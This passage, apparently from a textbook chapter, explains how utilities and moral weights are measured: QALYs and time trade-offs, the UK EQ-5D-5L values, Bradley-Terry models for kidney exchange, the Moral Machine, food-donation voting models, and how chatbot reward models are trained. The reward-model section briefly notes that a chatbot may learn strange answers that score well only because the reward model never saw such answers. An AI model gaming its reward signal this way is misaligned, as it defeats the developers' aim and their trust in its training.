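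People's answers can be far from additive. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports weights for five attributes of life with urinary problems, on a reversed scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is the worst state. If the harms were additive, the weights would total 1. They totalled 2.076 in one group of respondents and 3.158 in another. A single severe problem caused much of the total harm, and each further problem added less. The index therefore uses a multiplicative formula.

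### From answers to quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by the utility of the state in which someone spends it. Four years at a utility of 0.70 come to 2.8 QALYs, the same as 2.8 years in full health.

Because QALYs are calculated by multiplying a health state's utility by the time spent in it, the zero of the utility scale cannot be arbitrary. More time in a state adds QALYs if its utility is positive and subtracts them if its utility is negative. Zero must therefore go to a state that adds nothing however long it lasts, and health economists assign it to being dead. They assign 1 to full health, which fixes the unit. Using the same two points for everyone puts all answers on one scale by stipulation, whether or not a year of full health matters equally to everyone.

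Some respondents judge certain states to be worse than death, which the ordinary time trade-off cannot express because it would require a negative number of healthy years. In an older British procedure, respondents compared immediate death with a life of, say, ten years, of which they would spend *x* in full health and the rest in the bad state. At indifference, x + (10 − x)U = 0, so the state's utility is U = −x/(10 − x). If someone needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones, the utility is −1, but if they need nine and a half healthy years to make up for half a bad one, it is −19. Only the smallest unit of time on offer limits how negative the utility can be, so a few such answers can dominate an average.

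For states worse than death, researchers now generally put ten years of full health before ten years in the bad state, so that respondents have something to trade. The respondent compares this twenty-year life with *x* years of full health alone. If the two seem equally good, 10 + 10U = x, so U = (x − 10)/10. An answer of four years gives −0.6. An answer of zero gives −1, the lowest possible value, however much worse than death the respondent finds the state. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, combined this question with the ordinary one for states better than death. They tried the combined method on 121 people, and 95 per cent found it easy to understand.

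The newest British values are based on this composite version. They are for the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels of severity, so there are 3,125 possible states. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) gives the plan for the study, and *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) gives the results.

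Between January and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 1,200 adults, 1,102 by video and 98 in person. The sample matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Each participant practised on four states, including life in a wheelchair, and then valued ten states. The interviewer showed participants the ranking their answers implied and asked which answers they would reconsider. The researchers excluded those answers. They also planned to discard all of an interviewer's data if 40 per cent or more of that interviewer's sessions broke the protocol, for example by completing the ten tasks in under five minutes.

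Between them, the participants valued only 102 of the 3,125 states. To estimate the rest, the researchers fitted a statistical model that starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem, depending on its dimension and severity. The model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because the task cannot record anything worse. It gives a value of −0.567 to the worst state, which has extreme problems in every dimension.

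The model is additive, like the formula for Mr. Smith, but its weights come from the pooled answers of 1,200 people, while his came from gambles put to him alone. Critics of an earlier English study objected that a purely additive model leaves out how problems in different dimensions combine. Rowen and colleagues replied that they knew of no evidence that such interactions were needed, and that measuring all of them would take an unmanageable number of states. They did plan to test a term for having several severe problems at once.

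*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that the new values have applied since 27 August 2026 to the standard adult analyses of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on treatments for England's health service. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 survey answers with the new British values and the earlier English ones. The averages hardly differed, at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who called their own health very bad they were 0.243 and 0.313.

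### When the methods disagree

Suppose people value a health state at 0.85 in a standard gamble and at 0.70 in a time trade-off. A program that maximises total QALYs has enough money either to cure ten people of this state for ten years each or to save one person who will live for twenty years in full health.

| | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the state | 0.85 | 0.70 |
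| Gain from one year of cure | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ten people cured for ten years | 15 QALYs | 30 QALYs |
| One life saved | 20 QALYs | 20 QALYs |
| The program's choice | Save the life | Cure the ten |

Both columns use the same patients, treatments and utilitarian rule. They differ only in the question respondents were asked, and that difference changes who gets treated.

Britain's change of values has a similar effect, although both the old and the new set come from time trade-offs. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from a health economics research organisation, explains that the new utilities are higher on average and closer together. Extra years in imperfect health therefore count for more, and improvements in health count for less. NICE reported how the new values would have affected 39 past decisions. The cost of each QALY gained would have fallen by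 a median of 12 per cent for cancer medicines, and risen by a median of 59 per cent for medicines that treat other conditions, such as migraine or psoriasis, without extending life. NICE treats the second figure as uncertain because it comes from only 11 estimates, most of which involved very small QALY gains.

Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 studies from before 2000 and found that ratings strongly tended to give the lowest values and gambles the highest, with time trade-offs in between. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, asked 97 students to value three states using both a gamble and a time trade-off.

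| State and respondents | Source | Rating | Time trade-off | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate angina, 60 healthy volunteers | Morimoto and Fukui | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Leg pain from narrowed arteries, 260 patients | Morimoto and Fukui | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Mildest of three states, 97 students | Lipman and colleagues | – | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Middle state, same students | Lipman and colleagues | – | 0.61 | 0.71 |
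| Most severe state, same students | Lipman and colleagues | – | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The gaps between gamble and time trade-off in this table range from 0.07 to 0.13, so the gap of 0.15 in the example is somewhat high. A 2020 experiment by Attema and colleagues with 163 students found a much smaller average gap of about 0.03, though it was larger for worse states. Letting students discuss their answers in pairs and decide together did not reduce the gap.

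A difference between the utilities from two methods changes the program's choice only if the break-even utility, here 0.80, lies between them. With the angina values, ten cures are worth about 10 QALYs by gamble and 17 by time trade-off, so the program saves the life under either method. By direct rating, the cures are worth 28 QALYs, so the program cures the ten patients instead.

For a long time economists explained the gap by the way people value time. If distant years matter less to Mr. Smith than near ones, he gives up the last three of his ten years more readily, and the ratio 7/10 understates how good his state is. If the value of a life to him grows with the square root of its length, his utility is √7/√10, or 0.84, almost exactly the gamble's result. The gamble does not need this correction because the two long lives it compares are the same length.

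Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, argued that this account is incomplete because people do not choose by expected utility. He pointed to three departures. People overweight small probabilities, so a 15 per cent chance of death feels larger than it is and they demand better odds. They are loss-averse, meaning that they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. They also give extra weight to whichever quantity the question asks them to adjust, whether years or probabilities.

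Loss aversion alone can change an elicited utility substantially. If a respondent treats life in his present state as what he already has, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, his answer of 0.85 in a gamble corresponds to a utility of 0.85/(0.85 + 2 × 0.15), or 0.74. Ten cures are then worth 26 QALYs instead of 15, which changes the program's choice.

Lipman and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by measuring each student's loss aversion, weighting of probabilities and valuation of time, then correcting the answers for all three at once. The typical student weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. After correction, the gaps shrank from 0.09–0.13 to 0.01–0.04, too small to distinguish from chance.

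This is good evidence that these habits produce much of the gap, at least in students, but weaker evidence that the corrected numbers are right. When the researchers fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of using the measured points directly, gaps of about 0.1 remained. The correction also lowered all the values. The mildest state ended up at about 0.5 by both methods, while its official Dutch value is 0.876.

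Even within one method, the utility depends on how the interviewer searches for the point of indifference. The review of time trade-offs by Attema and colleagues compares changing the healthy lifespan on offer one unit at a time with jumping back and forth between high and low offers. The step-by-step search gives utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher, which would take 10 to 15 QALYs off the value of the ten cures.

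## How are moral weights learned from many people's choices?

Standard gambles and time trade-offs require people to find the exact point at which two options seem equally good. This is hard even when the question is about their own health. Few people could say how many injured cyclists would be as bad as one dead passenger, although Geisslinger and colleagues' self-driving car needs weights of roughly this kind. But most people can say which of two outcomes they would choose, so projects to learn moral weights from the public tend to collect many simple choices and use a statistical model to estimate the weights.

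Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe this as a standard way to learn how people want automated decisions to work, and list uses from driverless cars to kidneys, food banks and language models. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Designers describe each case by a list of features, such as the number and ages of the people at risk.
2. People answer pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two outcomes they prefer or judge right.
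3. A statistical model finds the utilities that best reproduce their answers.
4. The machine calculates utilities for new cases and picks the option with the highest.

Ten yes-or-no features can describe 1,024 cases, which form more than half a million pairs. If each feature adds a fixed amount to a case's utility, the model has to learn only ten weights, and it can then score cases that nobody has compared.

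These utilities measure what respondents prefer or judge right for everyone involved, not how well off each person would be. They resemble the overall values that HERA's designers assign to consequences, but they come from respondents' answers.

### From percentages to utilities

The best-known model for the third step is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive score *p* and treats every comparison as a contest:

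P(X over Y) = p_X / (p_X + p_Y)

Taking the natural logarithm of each score turns it into a utility, u = ln p. The formula then depends only on the difference between two utilities:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_X − u_Y))

Solving this for the difference gives u_X − u_Y = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 80 per cent of people choose X over Y, the odds are 4 to 1, and the utility difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90 per cent majority gives 2.20. If everyone chooses X, no finite difference is large enough.

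Bradley-Terry is a random-utility model. Such models assume that whenever someone compares two options, each option's utility is a fixed value plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The errors explain why people sometimes choose the option with the lower fixed value. They also set the unit of the scale, so a difference of 1.39 is large or small only relative to the typical size of the errors.

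Suppose respondents start to hurry, and the share choosing X falls from 80 per cent to two thirds. The estimated utility difference falls from 1.39 (ln 4) to 0.69 (ln 2), although nobody has changed their mind about how much better X is. The estimate would also be 1.39 if 80 per cent of respondents were certain that X is better and 20 per cent were certain that Y is better, so pooled answers can obscure how strongly anyone feels.

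The results also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes a normal distribution and, with its usual unit, converts the same 80 per cent into 0.84. These scales have an arbitrary zero and a unit that depends on how erratically people choose, whereas health economists fix the two ends of their scale at death and full health.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give a hypothetical example in which 63 out of 100 people would give a kidney to patient *a* rather than *b*, 72 would choose *a* over *c*, and 58 would choose *b* over *c*. The best-fitting scores for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 per cent. The fit is not exact because the model has only two free numbers to match three percentages. Multiplying all the scores by 10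 would leave the predictions unchanged.

### Weights for kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues wanted these scores for kidney exchanges. Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, and an exchange finds groups of such pairs who can trade donors. An algorithm chooses the set of trades with the highest total weight. In most exchanges a committee decides the weights, often in an opaque and ad hoc way, which makes them given utilities.

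To replace them with elicited ones, the researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which attributes of a patient should count. Age, health-related behaviour and general health were the most popular. They reduced each attribute to two levels, which made eight patient profiles, and asked another 289 people to choose between the profiles in each of the 28 possible pairs. The 8,092 choices produced the following scores. The last column converts each score to a utility by taking its logarithm.

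| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score *p* | Utility ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | −3.73 |
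| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | −5.89 |

For a 30-year-old, cancer in remission lowers the utility by 1.44 and heavy drinking by 2.27. A model with one weight per feature would add these and lower the utility by 3.71 when both are present, but the fitted figure is 3.33.

The designers of a utilitarian program also have to choose which column it adds up, because the score and utility columns describe the same answers equally well but can lead to different decisions. Suppose the program can help either two 30-year-olds who seldom drink and have cancer in remission, or one patient from the top row and one from the bottom row. The scores total 0.47 for the first pair and 1.00 for the second, so a program that adds scores should help the second pair. The utilities total −2.89 for the first pair and −5.89 for the second,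 so a program that adds utilities should help the first.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores as weights, but only to choose between sets of trades that would each help the maximum number of patients. Their respondents had never compared one patient with two, so the researchers thought it wrong to use the weights to make that choice. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm found a donor for about 62 per cent of patients of every profile. The weighted algorithm helped about as many patients overall, but it matched patients in the top row nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Nearly all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

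The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones running from 1 down to 0.993, which kept the order of the profiles. This hardly changed who got a kidney. Tie-breaking in this exchange therefore depended almost entirely on the ranking, and the choice between the two columns would seldom have mattered. It would matter much more if the program could choose one favoured patient over two others. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, which would need more detailed attributes, expert advice, and input from patients, donors and hospital staff.

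### The Moral Machine and the models fitted to it

The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected choices on a much larger scale. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, visitors see 13 accidents in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and they click on the outcome they prefer. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

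The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Awad and colleagues estimated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, but they did not fit utilities to the answers. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

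The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young people than for old people. If every such choice set young people against old ones, the young would be spared about 75 per cent of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a utility difference of about 1.07. German ethical guidelines from 2017 prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by age at all. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they do not conclude that governments should follow the public on this.

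According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, the weakest of the nine preferences was for letting the car continue on its course. The article also reports that people in a "Western" cluster of countries were much more likely than others to show a strong preference for saving the many. A single set of worldwide weights would average over these differences.

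Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned part of this data into a program that can choose. They used 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. Each outcome has 23 features, mostly counts of characters such as "female doctor" or "dog". For every voter *i*, the researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model in which the utility of an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of its features:

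uᵢ(x) = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + βᵢ₂₃x₂₃

They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights. In an emergency, the car would use the average weights to calculate the utility of each available outcome and choose the outcome with the highest utility. Adding up all the voters' fitted utilities would lead to the same choice, provided that one voter's unit of utility is worth the same as another's.

The researchers present the method as a form of voting and prove a theorem to support this. If the averaged model correctly describes how voters would rank the outcomes, the outcome with the highest average utility wins or ties for first under any voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never hurt an option for moving up in people's rankings. Many familiar rules qualify, so the designer does not have to choose among them.

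Averaging the individual models loses little information when judged against a slower method that samples rankings from those models and holds a vote. The program agreed with that method in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent of cases with ten. This comparison tests only the averaging step. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on those cases, and their individual models are probably rough because they answered only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 led to it 92.4 per cent of the time.

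Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to learn more from so few answers. They assume that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a shared average. One member's answers therefore help estimate another's weights, while each person's own answers move their estimate away from the average. They also break the characters down into more general features. A female doctor, for example, gets the weight for "female" plus the weight for "doctor". The probability that someone chooses to swerve follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course.

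To test this model, Kim and colleagues used 13 answers from each of 10,000 people. They fitted the weights to the first eight answers of up to 128 people at a time and predicted the other five. Accuracy improved as the group grew. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's.

In a further check of the model, response times among 1,727 Americans were longer for dilemmas where it predicted nearly even odds. This suggests that small fitted differences between options correspond to choices people find hard, but it does not show that the differences are the right size.

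Both models remained research projects. Noothigattu and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept and acknowledge that the scenarios leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, both of which Geisslinger and colleagues' car estimates. Kim and colleagues do not propose a way to combine people's weights into a decision.

### Models that vote on food donations

Participants in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) would have to live with the result, unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, who had no stake in the accidents they judged. The study worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often assigned donations by convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would mean longer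 drives for the volunteers.

Over a year, the researchers worked with an initial group of 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Participants used an online form to choose between two possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Each participant made 40 to 50 of these choices, and 13 later made another 50 to 100. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each person, using the same kind of model as Noothigattu and colleagues.

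Participants could also write their own scoring rule, assigning points for factors such as a high poverty rate or a short drive. Lee and colleagues report results for fourteen people's models, tested on 50 new comparisons. On average, the fitted weights were correct 83 per cent of the time and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. Accuracy varied widely, though. One volunteer's fitted model predicted only 56 per cent of her choices, barely better than chance, while her own rule predicted 80 per cent.

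Fifteen people chose between a model fitted to their answers and a model based on their own rule, and ten took the fitted one. One man rejected his fitted model although it predicted 90 per cent of his answers and his own rule predicted only 76 per cent. He trusted the principles he had thought through over his case-by-case choices. Because the model that better predicts a person's choices may not be the one that person endorses, a utilitarian designer has to decide whether the principles or the choices should count as the person's values.

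When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count, a voting rule, combines the rankings. With three recipients, a model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. The recipient with the most points goes to the top of the list. The Borda count does not use the size of the fitted differences, so it needs no common unit between people, but it treats a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one.

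Most participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others. On average they assigned 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Most said they favoured the staff for their knowledge of the whole operation. A utilitarian total would not weight people by group.

The algorithm spread past donations more fairly than the dispatchers had, without lengthening the journeys. The researchers built it into the charity's software as an aid that shows the top 12 recipients and leaves the final choice to a person. Their published results come from study sessions and historical data, not from live use. According to Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, 412 Food Rescue has since used a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, but this does not show that the tool runs the participants'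 models.

### Choosing between policies for scarce hospital beds

The kidney and food projects ask people about individual cases, but some values concern the pattern of decisions. For example, someone may want each age group to have a similar chance of treatment, and no single choice between two patients can express that. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, therefore asked people to compare entire policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients.

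The researchers generated 25 policies and simulated the effects of each using British data from spring and summer 2020. Respondents saw the number of life-years each policy would save, the overall survival rate, and, for each of six age groups, the chances of surviving and of getting a bed. The program also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which respondents did not see.

Johnston and colleagues' program starts with every possible set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, rather than fitting a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone-Mosteller model. After each answer, it rules out the sets that conflict with that answer, with some allowance for mistakes. It then recommends the policy with the highest worst-case utility across the remaining sets. It can also choose the next question to improve this recommendation, instead of asking at random.

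The final sample was 193 people from Mechanical Turk, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. Each answered ten questions selected by the program and ten random ones. They then compared the policies produced by each set of answers, without being told which was which. Among the 155 who had a preference, 94 preferred the policy from the selected questions and 61 preferred the other. The researchers describe this as an advantage of about 21 per cent.

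This test is better than most tests of elicited weights because people judged the recommendation itself. But it compares only two ways of asking questions, and the recommendation a person preferred need not be their favourite of the 25 policies. The study remained an experiment and produced a recommendation for each person, not a common policy. At least 128 of the 193 people gave a unique series of answers to the selected questions, so a hospital would still have had to settle their disagreements.

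### Scores for situations described in words

A list of features can describe choices about kidney allocation or car crashes, but nobody could write one for everything a chatbot might discuss. A language model can instead convert a description in ordinary words directly into a number. An early example is the utilitarianism task in the ETHICS dataset, from *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020).

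Paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from the viewpoint of a typical American. For instance, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the workers substantially disagreed, leaving about 23,000. They then trained a language model to give each scenario a number, with the more pleasant scenario in each pair getting the higher one.

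Here utility means pleasure, as it did for Bentham and for JEREMY. The test checks only whether the model puts the two scenarios in the right order. Hendrycks and colleagues chose comparisons partly because utilities have no natural zero or unit, and partly because workers would struggle to rate similar scenarios on a coarse scale.

Discarding the disputed pairs makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes most of the variation in choices that a random-utility model uses to set the unit of its scale. If everyone agrees that detergent is worse than a sour apple, their choices do not show how much worse. The size of the gap between the two scores then depends largely on how the model generalises and how long it trains. A program that added these scores would need other evidence that the gaps reflect how much worse one option is than another.

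The dataset tested how well language models could predict people's ethical judgments, and the models of 2020 could do so only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that this ability might later help to steer chatbots.

### How a reward model is trained

Chatbot developers use comparisons for steering in a more direct way. A rater reads a prompt and two answers written by a language model, then picks the better answer under guidelines that may cover accuracy, usefulness and safety. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which is typically a language model altered to output one number, *r*, for a prompt and an answer. The standard version applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these scores:

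P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. Suppose the model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, which gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picked B, the penalty is 1.31, and training lowers A's score relative to B's.

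The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot's answers drift too far from those of the model it started as. Without this penalty, the chatbot may learn to write strange answers that score well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them.

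Noothigattu and colleagues' car would calculate utilities at the moment of decision, whereas a reward model is used during training, and the chatbot normally answers users without using it. Raters judge which answer is better without estimating its effects on everyone concerned, so the reward model's scores do not measure total well-being. Raters also compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the model's predictions of their choices. A score of 3 for some medical advice and 2 for a poem therefore does not mean that the advice does more good.

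Flanigan and Si note that pairwise comparisons are still a dominant way of learning preferences for language models, but developers now use them alongside other methods. Another language model often makes the comparisons, guided by written principles, which is cheaper than paying people. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot's own probabilities to fit the comparisons. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward an answer for passing an automatic check, without using anyone's preferences. That leaves comparisons mostly for questions on which people can reasonably disagree.

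### The case for asking people

Philosophers have not agreed on a list of moral weights, and a machine may have to act before they do. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society's aggregated judgement can serve as an approximation in the meantime. They would use it only when technical and legal rules leave the matter open, so better principles could gradually replace it. Combining many judgements may also cancel out individual mistakes, but it will not cancel a prejudice that most people share.

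Lee and colleagues add practical reasons for learning weights from the people a decision affects. These people often know things that the system's designers do not, and they may reject a system that ignores them. Boston abandoned an algorithm for setting school start times after an outcry, although its designers had meant it to reduce racial disparities. Fitted weights also make trade-offs visible. Participants in Pittsburgh could see how much poverty counted relative to driving time in their own models and in those of other groups. One volunteer discovered that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter.

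These advantages depend on who answers. Most of the projects asked whoever visited a website or accepted a small payment. Even in Pittsburgh, the people who eat the donated food did not take part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

Designers also keep much control by choosing the features. The Moral Machine included social status and left out race. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that leaving race out is itself an ethical choice, and they deny that a record of people's preferences can establish what is right. Freedman and colleagues let respondents propose the features for kidney patients, which gave the public this choice too. The researchers still had to choose 30 and 70 as the two ages to compare, and the weight on age depends on the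 gap between them.

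## Can one person's good be measured as a number?

JEREMY's grades, time trade-offs and the scores for kidney patients all give a computer something to add. A critic can accept that the researchers did their work properly and still hold that the totals mean nothing. The argument has two premises:

1. Adding utilities requires at least an interval scale of how good outcomes are for a person.
2. No observation supplies such a scale. A person's words, choices and reactions show at most which outcomes are better for her, not by how much.

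The critic concludes that the sums have no meaning, even when they concern only one person.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since on an ordinal scale anyone can reverse a ranking of expected utilities by giving the outcomes new numbers in the same order. But the conclusion follows from the two premises only with a further assumption about meaning. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls it operationalism, the view that a term has definite content only if a measuring procedure goes with it. She considers this too strict, because nobody can define mass by a measuring procedure without also using notions such as force. She is just as critical of the opposite view, "primitivism", which allows people to rely on introspection alone. Someone who asks whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg" may insist that he can sense the answer, but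 his question still has no content. So neither the lack of a meter for well-being nor a defender's claim that he simply knows how much better health is than illness can settle the dispute. The second premise has to be tested against actual proposals.

### Measuring pleasure

Duration is easy to measure with a clock, but intensity, another of Bentham's dimensions of pleasure, is harder. He proposed measuring it in units of the faintest pleasure a person can distinguish as pleasure. Calling another pleasure seven times as intense assumes that it amounts to seven of these faint ones, and the unit doesn't include a method for counting them.

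Multiplying a pain's intensity by its length assumes that the intensity numbers show more than which pain is stronger. Sixty minutes of toothache at intensity 4 comes to 240, and twenty minutes of another pain at intensity 10 comes to 200, so the toothache is worse overall. But if the 10 means only that the second pain is stronger, 15 would do as well, and the second pain would then come to 300 and be worse overall.

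In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring a person's good by counting just-noticeable differences in pleasure. If his bath is warmed until he first notices that it has become more pleasant, Mr. Smith has gained one unit, and the next improvement he notices adds another. Greaves explains that such a scale requires that pleasure be the only thing that matters, that all states of pleasure can be ranked, and that there are finitely many states between any two, so that the steps can be counted. She thinks these assumptions may be highly doubtful. The method also treats every step as the same amount of good, wherever it falls on the scale.

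Research on other sensations also gives a reason to doubt this. For many of them, the smallest increase that people notice is roughly a fixed percentage of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same number of noticeable steps. But Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) point out in *Back to Bentham?* that when people put numbers on intensity directly, their reports often follow a power function, so each doubling multiplies the number by the same factor. If a stimulus doubles twice, counting steps might put the three levels at 0, 10 and 20, while direct reports put them at 5, 10 and 20. Both methods give the same order, but the second increase is the same size as the first when steps are counted and twice as large in the direct reports.

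Kahneman and colleagues call the measurement of pleasure "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest". They start from people's reports of how they feel at the time. In a Toronto hospital, for example, patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Other people could also detect such feelings to some extent. For another 53 patients, who gave no ratings during the procedure, the estimates of an observer in the room predicted fairly well how the patients judged it afterwards.

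Such a record resembles the output of a machine that Edgeworth imagined, which would trace a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be her happiness over the period. If the heights are merely ordinal, the area has no meaning. However, Kahneman and colleagues prove that ordinal reports can lead to a scale with a fixed zero and meaningful ratios. People must be able to identify a neutral state, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the ranking of whole episodes must meet three conditions:

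- Adding a neutral period does not change how good an episode is overall.
- Raising the pleasure at any moment never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing part of an episode with something better always makes the whole better, whatever the rest is like.

The extra information comes from how long each pain lasts. If ten minutes of pain at level 4 are exactly as bad as two minutes at level 8, then a minute at level 8 is five times as bad as a minute at level 4, even though the numbers 4 and 8 only rank the pains.

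Somebody has to judge that the two episodes are equally bad, and the patient may be a poor judge. The colonoscopies varied widely in length, averaging 23 minutes, but length had almost no correlation (0.03) with the patients' later ratings of the whole procedure. The average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted these ratings much better (0.67). In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in it for 90 seconds, and the water warmed by one degree during the last 30. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

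Rankings based on memory or choice therefore violate the theorem's conditions. Kahneman and colleagues treat the conditions as norms for whoever evaluates the record, possibly an outside observer. So the scale depends partly on that person's judgement about how to trade intensity against time, and the reports of discomfort do not contain that judgement.

The third condition has its own problem, because whether a strenuous walk makes a better afternoon than a book depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the condition applies to levels of pleasure, not to activities, and that any tiredness will already show up in the afternoon's reports. *Back to Kahneman* doubts that this can always work. The reports would have to capture everything relevant about each moment, and each episode would have to be independent of any others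 that accompany it. Episodes that meet both requirements may be hard to find.

Neuroscience might one day supply a scale directly. Greaves considers whether happiness might depend on how many neurons of a certain type fire per second, which would make the firing rate a natural unit. Nobody knows whether the brain works like this, and even if it does, twice the firing rate might not be twice as good. For pleasure, then, the second premise is correct that reports alone do not give an interval scale, but reports combined with contestable judgements about time can give one.

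### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Preferences can get their numbers from probabilities in much the same way as pleasures get theirs from minutes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a person's preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. It requires these preferences to satisfy four axioms, for any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: she prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
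- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then she likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if she ranks M between L and N, there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives her L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them she prefers.

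If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that she prefers L to M exactly when

Σₒ p_L(o) × u(o) > Σₒ p_M(o) × u(o)

She prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other function that represents her preferences this way has the form *a* × *u* + *b*, where *a* is positive, so *u* is an interval scale.

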